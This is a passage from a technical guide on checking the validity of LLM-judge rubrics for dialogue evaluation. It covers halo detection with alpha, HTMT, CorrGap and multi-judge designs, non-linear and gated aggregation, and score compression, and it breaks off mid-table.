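Five sub-scores with an average correlation of 0.93 have a standardized Cronbach's alpha of 4.65/4.72 = 0.985. Many guides treat anything above 0.9 as excellent, which suits five questions about one trait. In a rubric that is supposed to separate five qualities, an alpha this high means the sub-scores are nearly interchangeable. Halo, where the judge's overall impression influences every sub-score, raises alpha because everything the scores share is counted as signal.

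| Average correlation between five sub-scores | Alpha | Share of variance in the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 44% |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 68% |
| 0.93 | 0.985 | 94% |

The last column comes from a simple relative of factor analysis. It is the share of the total variation that lies along a single direction, (1 + (k − 1)r̄)/k when all the correlations are equal. Factor analysis itself looks for a few hidden variables that could account for the correlations:

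xᵢ = λᵢ₁f₁ + λᵢ₂f₂ + … + eᵢ

Each f is a hidden factor, each λ (a "loading") is the strength of the link between a sub-score and a factor, and eᵢ is the part of the sub-score that the factors don't explain. In the DSTC12 rubric, skill, talent and capability might sensibly load on one factor and non-repetition on another. If every sub-score loads heavily on the same factor, the rubric effectively measures only one dimension. Factor analysis doesn't identify what that factor is, so it could be the chatbots' general ability or the judge's general impression.

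The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, is a more direct test of discriminant validity, the evidence that scores meant to measure different things do in fact differ. It needs at least two questions per dimension:

HTMT = average correlation between dimensions / √(average correlation within one × average correlation within the other)

Suppose two differently worded questions about empathy correlate at 0.8, two about relevance correlate at 0.7, and the four pairs that mix the dimensions have an average correlation of 0.6. HTMT is then 0.6/√(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.80. An HTMT of 1 would mean that questions about different dimensions correlate as strongly as questions about the same one. Researchers often treat values above 0.85 or 0.90 as a warning that the dimensions may not be distinct. DSTC12 asks only one question per dimension, so a developer would have to write a second version of each question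 before using HTMT.

Feuer and colleagues combine these ideas in an index of psychometric validity:

index = (average α + average normalized loading ratio + 1 − average HTMT) / 3

The loading ratio is a criterion's loading on its own factor divided by its largest loading on any other. A formula converts this ratio to a value between 0 and 1, so that a ratio of 1.5 becomes 0.5. Alpha is calculated separately for each criterion, with the benchmark's 500 questions as the items, so here it measures how consistent the criterion is from one question to the next. With so many items, alpha is high almost automatically. Even an average correlation of 0.1 between questions gives an alpha of 0.98.

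This means the index can be well above zero even when the criteria have collapsed into one. Suppose alpha is 0.98, the loading ratio is 1 (which becomes 0.27) and HTMT is 0.95 (which becomes 0.05). The index is then (0.98 + 0.27 + 0.05)/3 = 0.43, and three quarters of that comes from alpha. Feuer and colleagues also convert the index into points on the judge's scale, using √(1 − index) × 4, which gives 3.0 here. Those points are hard to interpret because the index is an average of three unlike quantities, not a share of variance. Reporting the three parts separately would be clearer.

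### Using several judges to detect halo

These statistics can show that sub-scores overlap, but not why. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed investigating the cause by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. For a dialogue rubric, the dimensions are the traits and different judges can be the methods.

The table applies the earlier model to two judges that score empathy and relevance. Each score now also has a random error with a variance of 0.5, and the halo, where present, has a variance of 1.

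| | Real overlap | Each judge has its own halo | Both judges have the same halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| True correlation between empathy and relevance | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Same judge, different dimensions | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Different judges, same dimension | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Different judges, different dimensions | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

A developer with only one judge sees a correlation of 0.52 in all three cases. Adding a second judge reveals halo that is specific to each judge, because the correlation between one judge's empathy scores and the other's relevance scores then falls to 0.12. If the overlap is real, the correlation stays at 0.52.

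It also stays at 0.52 if both judges have the same halo. This is a serious possibility, because language models learn from much of the same text and several of them might favor the same fluent style. At least one of the methods should be something other than a language model, such as human ratings or, for repetition, a program that counts repeated phrases. If the sub-scores measure different things, a judge's relevance scores should agree more closely with people's relevance scores than with people's empathy scores.

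### Near-identical sub-scores in practice

Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of their five criteria, averaged over four judges. They interpret this as the judges failing to separate the criteria, but some of the correlation probably reflects real differences in chatbot quality, since the weakest chatbots are likely to be bad at almost everything.

The prompt adds more overlap. According to the prompt, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Correctness also includes following instructions about style, although style is a separate criterion. Even a judge that followed the prompt perfectly would therefore produce correlated scores. Copying between scores within a response is probably not the main cause of the overlap, since scoring each criterion separately left the chatbots' ranking mostly unchanged.

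In the study of 3,041 student answers, Zhao and colleagues found correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 between the judges' scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology. Each judge saw the question, the student's answer and the instructor's ideal answer, and returned all its scores in one response. The answers averaged only 542 characters, which leaves a student little room to reason well about points the answer doesn't cover. The instructors gave each answer a single grade, so there are no human sub-scores to show how much overlap is normal.

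The judges' written comments, however, mostly listed what was missing from an answer. They pointed out a misconception in 4.8% to 7.4% of comments, compared with 15.0% for instructors. For answers that instructors graded from 0 to 2, the figures were 5% to 7% and 31.5%. If a judge also looks mainly for what is missing when scoring reasoning and terminology, all three scores will rise and fall with coverage. Zhao and colleagues call the result a "holistic assessment presented in analytic clothing". They classified the comments by searching for terms such as "confus" and "incorrect", so the percentages are approximate, but the gap for weak answers is large.

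For dialogues, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, reported that ChatGPT, Google's PaLM-2 and the open model Tulu-13B gave "highly similar" scores across dimensions. Tulu answered a separate yes-or-no question for each dimension, so it had no earlier scores to copy. These models are old, but the study usefully compared each judge's overall score with the average of its scores for coherence, engagingness, diversity and informativeness.

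Averaging the sub-scores should help only if they contain different errors that can cancel out. For ChatGPT, averaging made almost no difference. The correlation with the reference scores for whole dialogues was 0.709 for the average and 0.707 for the overall score. For Chimera-13B, an open model with more varied sub-scores, averaging raised the correlation from 0.563 to 0.680. However, GPT-4 supplied the reference scores for five of the six dialogue datasets and rated every dimension in one response, so the reference scores may also contain a halo effect.

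### CorrGap

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, measure halo by looking at texts whose qualities diverge. If a judge's relevance score depends partly on coherence, the judge should be least accurate when a text is relevant but incoherent, or coherent but irrelevant. Their measure, CorrGap, needs human scores on every dimension. For each target dimension, the calculation has five steps:

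1. Convert the human scores on every dimension to percentiles, because people may use the scale differently for different dimensions.
2. For each text, take the difference between its percentile on the target dimension and its average percentile on the others, ignoring the sign.
3. Group the texts by their human score on the target dimension. Within each group, put the half with the larger differences in a "high-variance" set and the rest in a "low-variance" set.
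4. Calculate the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores in each set.
5. Subtract one correlation from the other and ignore the sign.

For example, suppose people gave two replies the same high score for naturalness, putting both at the 80th percentile. The first averages the 75th percentile on the other dimensions, and the second averages the 20th. The differences are 5 and 60 points, so the second reply is more likely to go into the high-variance set. Splitting the texts within each human score gives both sets nearly the same spread of human scores. Without this step, one set could have a lower correlation just because its scores varied less.

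Li and Chaturvedi measured CorrGap for FactScore, a method that breaks a summary into small facts and looks for each one in the source document, so style has little opportunity to affect the score. FactScore's CorrGap was 0.05 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.12 to 0.22 for ordinary judges scoring the same dimension.

The comparison with FactScore is also some evidence against the objection that the gap comes from errors in the human scores. If people misjudged some texts on the target dimension, those texts could look uneven when they aren't, and even a judge without halo would agree less with people on uneven texts. But FactScore was compared with the same human scores and had no significant gap. Agreement between the human annotators was also similar in the two sets, though annotators who shared a halo would agree with each other too.

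The dialogue data come from Topical-Chat, with six possible replies to each of 60 conversations about factual topics. People rated every reply for engagingness, naturalness, coherence and groundedness (use of the supplied facts). The table gives results for five judges that wrote an analysis before each score.

| Judge | Average correlation with people (Kendall's τ) | Average CorrGap | Dimensions with a significant gap |
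|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.51 | 0.09 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 2 of 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.13 | 3 of 4 |
| Ministral-14B | 0.49 | 0.17 | 4 of 4 |

The judges agree with people about equally well, but the largest gap is nearly twice the smallest, and the usual correlation with human scores would not reveal this difference. Across the Llama, Gemma and Qwen judges in the table, the gap was largest for naturalness (0.14) and close to zero for engagingness (0.015). For six of the eight judges, the gap was larger among replies that people rated poorly.

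These gaps somewhat overstate halo because CorrGap ignores the sign of the difference and is therefore above zero even when there is no halo. With about 180 replies in each set, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.05. The significance test may also be too lenient, because its p-values averaged about 0.24 in a simulation with no dependence between dimensions, where a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5. The evidence for halo is much stronger in news summaries, where the same judging method gave gaps of 0.20 to 0.30.

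These judges scored each dimension separately, but some of the spillover between dimensions appears in their written assessments. When Llama-3.3-70B assessed a summary's relevance, its assessment included criticism that the text was disjointed and lacked narrative flow, which are faults of coherence. DimCheck, Li and Chaturvedi's method for removing such remarks, is one of several possible fixes.

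### Comparing LLM judges with trained raters

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 audit by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, uses essays to examine whether LLM judges show more halo than human raters.

| Part of the design | Details |
|---|---|
| Portuguese essays | 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on eight topics |
| Portuguese scores | Five competencies, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total of 0 to 1,000; one set of human scores per essay, from unidentified evaluators |
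| English essays | 1,400 from the ASAP collection, 350 from each of four writing tasks; two trained raters per essay |
| Judges | Six Claude models, three Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and Qwen3-32B |
| Repeats | Three scores per judge for every essay, at a temperature of 0.7 |
| Format | All scores in one short response, with no room for written reasoning |
| Extra tests | Reworded rubrics, a temperature of 0, and a single overall score instead of five competencies |

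All 12 judges scored every Portuguese essay, which would be impractical with human raters. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable before the English essays were scored, leaving 11 judges for those. The judges include five pairs of older and newer models, so the audit can also measure what changes when a developer replaces a judge. The audit made 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, and amended them once before calculating any of the main results. Fixing them early matters because halo can be measured in many ways, and a researcher who tries several can usually find one that gives a striking result.

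The audit measures what remains after removing each essay's general quality. A many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying raters, predicts how likely a judge is to give score k instead of the next one down:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ω − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the competency, ω an adjustment for the scoring round and τₖ the difficulty of reaching score k. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar, argument and structure, the residuals are positively correlated. The judge's residual halo is the average of these correlations over all pairs of competencies.

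On the Portuguese essays, the judges' residual halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 for two Claude Sonnet models to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. The planned human baseline came from trained raters on two of the English tasks. Their residual halo was 0.00 to 0.07 on one task and 0.26 on the other, or 0.148 pooled. The judges exceeded the pooled figure by 0.116, just above the planned margin of 0.10, so they seemed to be at or above the human range.

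But this compared judges on Portuguese competencies with people on English ones. After an independent review raised the problem, Sunkavalli had the 11 remaining judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to everyone's scores. The result reversed:

| | Judges' range | Judges' median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP task 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
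| ASAP task 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either task. The audit found no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained raters, but it treats the question as unresolved.

That caution seems right, because the same people's residual halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when the judges were added to the model. This is probably because 11 judges outweigh two people in the estimate of an essay's quality. If the judges share a general impression, the model treats it as quality and removes it from their residuals. A person who disagrees with that impression then appears too generous or too harsh on every trait, which registers as halo. The same-essay check may therefore have favored the judges. Fitting the model with two judges and two people at a time would be a fairer comparison.

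The audit also found that scoring each competency in a separate call roughly halved residual halo among six cheaper judges. This suggests at least part of the overlap comes from the judging procedure rather than the essays.

### Changing one quality at a time

Sub-scores can rise and fall together because the qualities they measure occur together in the dialogues, or because of a halo effect, in which the judge or its rubric causes one impression to affect several scores. The most direct way to separate these causes is to change one quality of a dialogue, keep the rest the same, and see which scores change.

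Zhang and colleagues damaged dialogues in specific ways and counted how often the matching score fell by more than a set amount. ChatGPT's coherence score fell that far for 53.5% of dialogues with shuffled turns, but its informativeness score fell that far for only 4.0% of dialogues with content removed. This is only the first half of a test for halo, which should also record the scores that ought to stay the same.

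Suppose a developer removes the sympathetic remarks from 50 dialogues. The average empathy score falls from 4.0 to 2.5, as it should, but relevance also falls, from 4.2 to 3.6, or 0.4 points for each point of empathy lost. If people who compare the two versions see no difference in relevance, that drop is halo. The developer can repeat the test with other qualities. If adding repetition lowers every score but removing sympathy lowers only empathy, repetition is probably a salient dimension for this judge.

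The human comparison is necessary because few edits change only one quality. Shuffling the turns of a conversation damages its coherence but also makes many replies irrelevant to the message before them, so a judge is right to lower both the coherence and relevance scores.

Where editing is impractical, the developer can look for dialogues that are already strong on one quality and weak on another, such as those where a warm chatbot wanders off topic or an accurate one ignores the user's distress. Twenty of each would probably reveal more about halo than another 120 ordinary conversations in which the good chatbots do well on every quality.

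## What does a non-linear relation indicate?

Dialogue quality can peak at a moderate level of proactivity, because a chatbot that never takes the initiative is dull and one that constantly does is tiresome. Suppose a judge scores 100 dialogues for proactivity, with 20 at each level from 1 to 5, and the overall scores at those levels are 2, 4, 5, 4 and 2. The proactivity score then predicts the overall score perfectly, yet Pearson's correlation is zero because the rise at low levels cancels the fall at high ones. A developer who looked only at correlations would wrongly conclude that proactivity doesn't matter.

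A non-linear relation may reflect what users want, but it can also come from a flaw in the rubric, the judge's scoring tendencies, or the mix of dialogues.

### Finding a curve

The correlation ratio, η (eta), can detect a relation of any shape. It groups the dialogues by sub-score and compares the groups' average overall scores:

η² = Σ nₖ(ȳₖ − ȳ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here nₖ is the number of dialogues at level k of the sub-score, ȳₖ is their average overall score, and ȳ is the average overall score for all dialogues. In the proactivity example, dialogues with the same proactivity score all have the same overall score, so η = 1. Unlike a correlation, η depends on which score is used to predict the other. Dialogues with an overall score of 2, 4 or 5 all have an average proactivity of 3, so η = 0 when the overall score is used to predict proactivity.

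A monotone fit is a compromise between a straight line and separate averages. It can bend or jump but never fall. Whenever the average at one level is lower than the average at the level below, the fit replaces both with their combined average, and repeats this until no falls remain. Comparing the three fits narrows down the shape:

| Shape | Overall scores at sub-scores 1 to 5 | R² of the line | R² of the monotone fit | η² |
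|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flat at the top | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Step | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rise and fall | 2, 4, 5, 4, 2 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

If the monotone fit is clearly better than the line, the relation has a bend, a step or a flat stretch. If the separate averages are clearly better than the monotone fit, the overall score falls somewhere as the sub-dimension score rises. A correlation can easily hide a curve, as in the flat-topped example, whose R² of 0.94 would satisfy most developers.

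With real scores, η² exceeds r² by chance alone. For 120 dialogues and five levels, the average gap is about 0.025 even when the two scores are unrelated. An F-test can show whether a gap is larger than chance would explain:

F = ((η² − r²) / (k − 2)) / ((1 − η²) / (n − k))

Here k is the number of levels and n the number of dialogues. With r² = 0.36 and η² = 0.42, F is 3.97 and p is about 0.01. Like a correlation, a bend can depend on just a few low-scoring dialogues.

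Plots of residuals against each sub-score can then show where the relation bends. In the flat-topped example, the residuals at the five levels are −0.2, 0, +0.2, +0.4 and −0.4. They rise steadily and then drop at the last level, where the overall score stops increasing. If the overall score instead rises and then falls, the residuals are negative at both ends and positive in the middle.

When there are many sub-scores, a single test can check the whole regression. Ramsey (1969) proposed several tests for errors in a regression's specification, such as the wrong shape or a missing variable. The version in common use, known as RESET, has three steps:

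1. Fit the ordinary linear regression and calculate the predicted overall score, ŷ, for each dialogue.
2. Fit the regression again with ŷ² and ŷ³ as extra predictors.
3. Use an F-test, as R Documentation's *resettest* describes, to see whether the extra predictors improve the fit by more than chance.

For 120 dialogues and nine sub-scores, a rise in R² from 0.60 to 0.63 gives F = 4.4 and p = 0.015. The test adds only two predictors, while including all the squares and products would add 45, so it is much less prone to overfitting.

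However, RESET would miss the proactivity curve. The linear regression gives proactivity a weight of zero, so neither ŷ nor its powers contain information about it. According to the manual for PanelBox, a statistics library, the test can also miss an omitted variable whose effect is linear, and powers of ŷ may overlap heavily with the original predictors. A developer should therefore plot every sub-score even if the regression passes RESET.

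### Compensatory and non-compensatory rules

Some non-linear relations come from how a judge combines its sub-scores. Under a compensatory rule, such as an average, a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another, which doesn't happen under a non-compensatory rule, such as taking the minimum. Two dialogues with sub-scores of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 4, 4, 4, 4 both have a mean of 4, but their minimums are 1 and 4. If the 1 is for safety, few developers would consider the dialogues equally good.

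In 1970, Hillel Einhorn studied two non-compensatory rules. A conjunctive rule requires an acceptable score on every attribute, while a disjunctive rule needs only one outstanding score. He approximated them with smooth formulas that a regression can fit:

conjunctive: y = Π xⱼ^bⱼ

disjunctive: y = Π (1 / (a − xⱼ))^bⱼ

Here Π means that the terms are multiplied together, each b is a weight, and a is a number slightly above the top of the scale. Taking logarithms turns both into ordinary linear regressions. With equal weights of ¼ and a = 6, the rules treat the two dialogues very differently:

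| Rule | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Better dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.00 | Tie |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 4.00 | Second |
| Conjunctive formula | 3.34 | 4.00 | Second |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 4.00 | First |
| Disjunctive formula | 0.67 | 0.50 | First |

The disjunctive formula is on a different scale, so only the order of its two values matters. The conjunctive formula can't handle scores of zero, because zero has no logarithm. With a rubric like the one in ToolTurns, you would need to add a small constant to every score.

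Einhorn found that these formulas fitted some decision data better than a linear one. But Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, noted that linear models had described most human judgments well and that evidence for other strategies was rare. According to Ogilvie, Einhorn had shown that the conjunctive rule is more appropriate when wrongly accepting something has serious consequences. A company checking whether a chatbot is safe to release is in that situation.

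A good linear fit doesn't prove that a judge is averaging, though, because a linear formula can imitate even a pure minimum. Take two normally distributed sub-scores with equal variance and a correlation of ρ. Their minimum is their mean minus half the distance between them. Only the mean is linear in the sub-scores, and the two parts are uncorrelated, which gives:

R² = (1 + ρ) / ((1 + ρ) + 0.363 × (1 − ρ))

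The 0.363 is 1 − 2/π, which comes from the variance of an absolute difference. A linear regression accounts for 73% of the variation in the minimum when the sub-scores are uncorrelated, 89% when ρ = 0.5, and 98% when ρ = 0.9. Profiles like 5, 5, 5, 1 are rare when sub-scores are highly correlated, so we can hardly tell from the data which rule combines them. The same applies to the small gains that Feuer and colleagues got from squares and products, since most of their criteria overlapped heavily.

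A more economical approach is to measure how uneven each dialogue's sub-scores are. Ganzach and Czaczkes (1995), in *On detecting nonlinear noncompensatory judgment strategies*, compared Einhorn's formulas on 12 datasets with alternatives that include this "scatter" model:

overall = b₀ + Σ bⱼxⱼ + c × s

Here s is the spread of a single dialogue's sub-scores, measured, for example, by their standard deviation. The standard deviation is 1.73 for sub-scores of 5, 5, 5, 1 and zero for 4, 4, 4, 4, so with c = −0.5 the uneven dialogue would lose almost 0.9 points. A negative c suggests that the judge penalizes weak spots, and a positive c suggests that it rewards strong points.

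Made-up profiles can directly test how a judge combines sub-scores. In Rotundo and Sackett's *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance to Global Ratings*, managers in five jobs read descriptions of imaginary employees and rated their overall performance, and the researchers used these ratings to estimate each manager's weights. In *Further Evidence on the Negativity Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Petersen, Kaplan and Samuels (2017) had evaluators compare two managers whose results were equal under a linear rule. One had results both above and below target, and the other had only results above target. A developer could give an LLM judge sets of sub-scores such as 5, 5, 5, 1 and 4, 4, 4, 4 without any dialogue and ask for an overall score. This would show how the judge combines numbers, although it may combine them differently when it also has a transcript.

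### How a deliberate gate looks in the data

Under a gate, the strictest non-compensatory rule, failure on one dimension fixes or caps the aggregate score. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tests chatbots that support people caring for relatives, using scripted conversations of 3 to more than 20 turns. Its aggregate is normally a weighted average from 0 to 100, but it becomes zero if the chatbot misses a crisis, gives medical advice, provides harmful information or encourages emotional dependence.

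In one worked example, a user named Maria, who looks after her mother, asks how to space her medication. The chatbot responds well for four turns and warns her against doubling a dose, but in the fifth it recommends doses 8 to 12 hours apart.

| Dimension | Score |
|---|---|
| Crisis safety | 95 |
| Regulatory compliance | 0 |
| Trauma-informed flow | 88 |
| Belonging | 90 |
| Memory hygiene | 100 |
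| Actionable support | 75 |
| Relational quality | 92 |
| Overall | 0 |

Under the benchmark's published weights, these seven scores average about 75, even with the zero for compliance. The pass mark is 70, so without the gate the chatbot would have passed this conversation.

A plot of crisis safety against the overall score would show two groups of dialogues, a rising band and a flat row at zero. A linear regression would predict overall scores that are far too high for the dialogues in the row. If the gate that sets these scores to zero is deliberate, the developer can check that the dialogues scored zero are exactly the ones with a recorded violation, then fit the regression to the rest.

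The way the software stores a failure can greatly change the correlations. Madad's worked example keeps the original sub-scores, but the scoring process described in the paper sets them all to zero along with the overall score. In a hypothetical dataset, 20% of dialogues fail for reasons unrelated to two sub-scores, A and B. Among the other 80%, every score averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, A has a correlation of 0.80 with the overall score, and A and B are uncorrelated.

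| What the software stores for a failed dialogue | Correlation of A with overall | Correlation of A with B |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.80 | 0 |
| Overall score set to zero | 0.19 | 0 |
| Every score set to zero | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The judge's scores are the same in all three rows, so the judge neither ignores its own rubric nor has an extreme halo effect. It appears to ignore the rubric when only the overall score is set to zero, and appears to have the halo effect when every score is set to zero.

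Published averages may leave out the gate. Madad reports that three of the four chatbots tested gave prohibited medical advice in most scenarios. If each of those conversations had counted as zero, the three chatbots' overall scores would average below 50%. Their published averages range from 65.4% to 75.9% because they are weighted averages of the dimension scores, without the gate.

Some gates sort answers into ranked groups. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), which studies reasoning tasks, uses a judge's score to rank answers with the same level of supporting evidence, but never to move an answer into a higher group. This rule would produce separate bands on a plot. An undeclared gate can produce a similar pattern. If the answers with the largest negative residuals all score 1 on the same dimension, the judge is probably applying a gate that the rubric doesn't mention.

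### Flattening at the top or bottom

A relation that flattens at the top may simply reflect diminishing returns. Once every reply is on topic, more relevance can't improve the conversation much. Some benchmarks build this in. Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HeartBench*, score Chinese counseling dialogues with a checklist and convert the points for each dimension using a logarithm:

score = ln(points − minimum + 1) / ln(maximum − minimum + 1)

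If the points run from 0 to 10, the first point adds 0.29 to the score and the tenth adds only 0.04, so a plot of points against the final score would curve even if the judge made no mistakes. The shrinking increments are meant to stop a chatbot from raising its score by adding more and more comforting phrases.

A non-linear relation can mean that the rubric's top scores are too easy to reach. If most competent dialogues earn an overall score of 5, the judge can't score the best ones any higher, so a plot of overall score (vertical axis) against sub-score flattens at the top. If the top sub-score is too easy to reach, the curve steepens there instead, because dialogues of very different quality all get a 5 for relevance, for example.

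Judges also tend to be generous. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, scoring the preferred and rejected answers in each pair separately. Qwen2.5 70B and the specialized judge Selene-1 gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. A rejected answer can still be fairly good, so the high average alone doesn't prove a bias. More troubling, Llama 70B gave both answers the same score in about 42% of pairs on a five-point scale and 27% on a ten-point scale.

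These were single answers, but a similar test would work for dialogues. A developer can take 30 dialogues with an overall score of 5 and ask people, or the judge itself, to compare them in pairs. If the comparisons consistently favor dialogues with higher relevance scores, the overall scale doesn't capture a real difference. If they show no preference, the curve probably flattens at the top because of diminishing returns. Comparing dialogues with an overall score of 1 in the same way can show whether the judge gives that score to both mediocre and terrible ones.

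### Compression and regression to the mean

A judge can also compress the whole scale by scoring weak texts too high and strong ones too low. In the essay audit in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges seemed to do this on the Brazilian exam. On its 1,000-point scale, their scores averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth.

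But sorting essays by an imperfect human score produces this pattern even when the judge is accurate, because of regression to the mean. Many essays with very high scores got them partly because the rater happened to be generous. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.7, essays scored 200 points above average are actually about 140 points above it. An accurate judge would score them about 60 points lower than the human did, and would score the lowest-scored essays correspondingly higher.

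The audit checked whether random error in the human scores could explain the compression, using the English essays, which had each been scored by two people. It sorted the essays by the first person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the second person's. Random error in the first person's scores affects the sorting but not the comparison, so any remaining compression should be real.

| English writing task | Median change in the judges' gap from weak to strong essays, as a share of the scale | Result |
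|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | −14% | Compression in all 11 judges |
| Task 2 | Not reported | No compression |
| Task 7 | −27% | Compression in all 11 judges |
| Task 8 | +8% | The reverse of compression |

The audit therefore treats the Brazilian figures as upper bounds. Compression depends on the writing task, so a developer can't assume that a judge shows it, or correct for it, without checking the dialogues being scored. That check requires two independent human scores for each dialogue. This wasn't possible with DSTC12, because only the student who held each conversation filled in the survey.

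Compressing scores evenly across the scale makes the line less steep but doesn't change the correlation. If a judge compresses one end of the scale more than the other, the line curves. Random errors in a sub-score also make its slope shallower. For example, if the true slope is 0.9 and the sub-score has a reliability of 0.7, the fitted slope will be about 0.63. A shallow slope can also mean that the dimension matters less to the judge. Scoring each dialogue twice gives an estimate of the sub-score's reliability.

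### Bends and steps

A gradual bend often means that the steps on a scale are unequal. *AGORA* (2026) models this with cutpoints like those in ordinal regression:

P(score ≥ k) = σ(αθ − βₖ)

Here θ is the hidden quality, α is how strongly the judge responds to it, βₖ is the cutpoint for score k, and σ converts any number to a probability. For a dialogue of average quality (θ = 0), a judge gives a 5 half the time if its highest cutpoint is 0, but 5% of the time if it is 3. Each judge has separate cutpoints for each dimension, so two scores can both track quality and still form a curve when plotted against each other.

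A bend like this hardly matters for ranking dialogues on one dimension, because the order stays the same. But it affects a composite score, because a one-point gain represents a bigger improvement in quality at some levels than at others. If people's scores show the same bend, it may instead reflect a real preference. For example, users may care far more about avoiding a bad conversation than about having an excellent one.

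A step is a sudden jump, such as an overall score that stays near 2 for relevance scores of 1 to 3 and then jumps to 5. A step makes sense if users need the chatbot to complete a task, since a train booking either succeeds or fails. It can also come from a badly written rubric level. If the rubric describes a 4 as "relevant and factually correct" but the lower levels mention only relevance, accuracy starts to affect the score only at 4.

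The judge may also be biased toward certain scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers it scored, while GPT-4o tended to give a 4. When they listed the level descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5, 20% to 46% of the scores changed, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may be random, because they didn't measure how often scores change when the prompt stays the same.

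A developer can separate these causes by splitting the description of the suspicious level into two and scoring the dialogues again. The rubric caused the jump if it moves with the words "factually correct" to a different number, and the judge probably caused it if it stays at the same number. Changing the number of levels separates the causes less well, since *JudgeMoE* (2026) found that the range of the scale and the method of extracting the score both alter how judges behave.

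### A rise followed by a fall

The benign explanation for a hump is that users can like a behavior only up to a point. Many people would like a travel assistant to suggest a cheaper train, but not to ask about their childhood. The rubric is at fault if it assumes that more is always better. DSTC12 defines proactivity as anticipating the user's needs, which leaves unclear whether unwanted suggestions should raise or lower the score. One judge might give a pushy chatbot a 5 for effort, and another a 2 for misreading the user.

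A judge can also create a hump by rewarding a superficial feature. If it gives long replies higher proactivity scores but lower overall scores, the overall score will drop at the high end of the proactivity scale even when the suggestions are useful. Comparing dialogues of similar length should then remove the drop.

A more direct test is to write three versions of the same dialogue, with zero, one and five useful suggestions, and have both people and the judge score them. If both give the version with one suggestion the highest score, the hump is real. The regression then needs a squared proactivity term, which raises R² from 0 to 0.99 in the example at the start of this section.

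### A slope that depends on another sub-score

In some dialogues, an extra point of relevance raises the overall score a lot, and in others it makes no difference. The judge may be applying a sensible priority, since relevant advice isn't worth much if it is dangerous. The pattern is clearest under a minimum rule, where the overall score is the lower of relevance and safety. At a safety score of 5, the overall score rises point for point with relevance, but at a safety score of 2, it stops rising once relevance reaches 2. If the overall score is plotted against relevance, the dialogues form a wedge with none above the diagonal.

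The rubric can cause a similar pattern by defining one dimension in terms of another. If the description of high empathy requires an accurate understanding of the user's problem, empathy scores can't rise much in dialogues where the chatbot misunderstood. The judge may also ignore the other dimensions after finding one serious fault, a form of the halo effect.

To check whether one sub-score's effect on the overall score depends on another, a developer can split the dialogues by the second sub-score and compare the slopes, or add the product of the two sub-scores to the regression and see whether it improves predictions on new dialogues. To find the cause, the developer can make replies less relevant in both safe and unsafe dialogues. A judge that puts safety ahead of relevance should lower the relevance score by a similar amount in both, but change the overall score only in the safe ones.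 If the relevance score barely changes in the unsafe dialogues, the judge isn't assessing relevance separately from safety.

### Reversed slopes and reversed numbers

A negative slope between a sub-score and the aggregate may just mean that high scores are bad on that dimension, as they are for "concerning" in Petri. Real trade-offs can also produce a negative slope, for instance when thorough answers score high for completeness and low for conciseness. A negative regression weight alone isn't enough to show that a sub-score falls as the aggregate rises, since overlap between sub-scores can make a weight negative.

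Judges may also have trouble with the numbers themselves. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on five benchmarks of summaries and chatbot answers. The researchers reversed the numbering of each rubric, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and left the descriptions unchanged. They then converted the new scores back by subtracting them from 6, or from 11 on a ten-point scale. If a judge follows the descriptions, its converted scores should match its original ones.

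Some scores changed in all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. Judges also change some scores when nothing is different, so Kim and colleagues ran the original rubric twice and calculated:

deficit = agreement between two identical runs − agreement after reversal

| Judge and benchmark | Identical runs | After reversal | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
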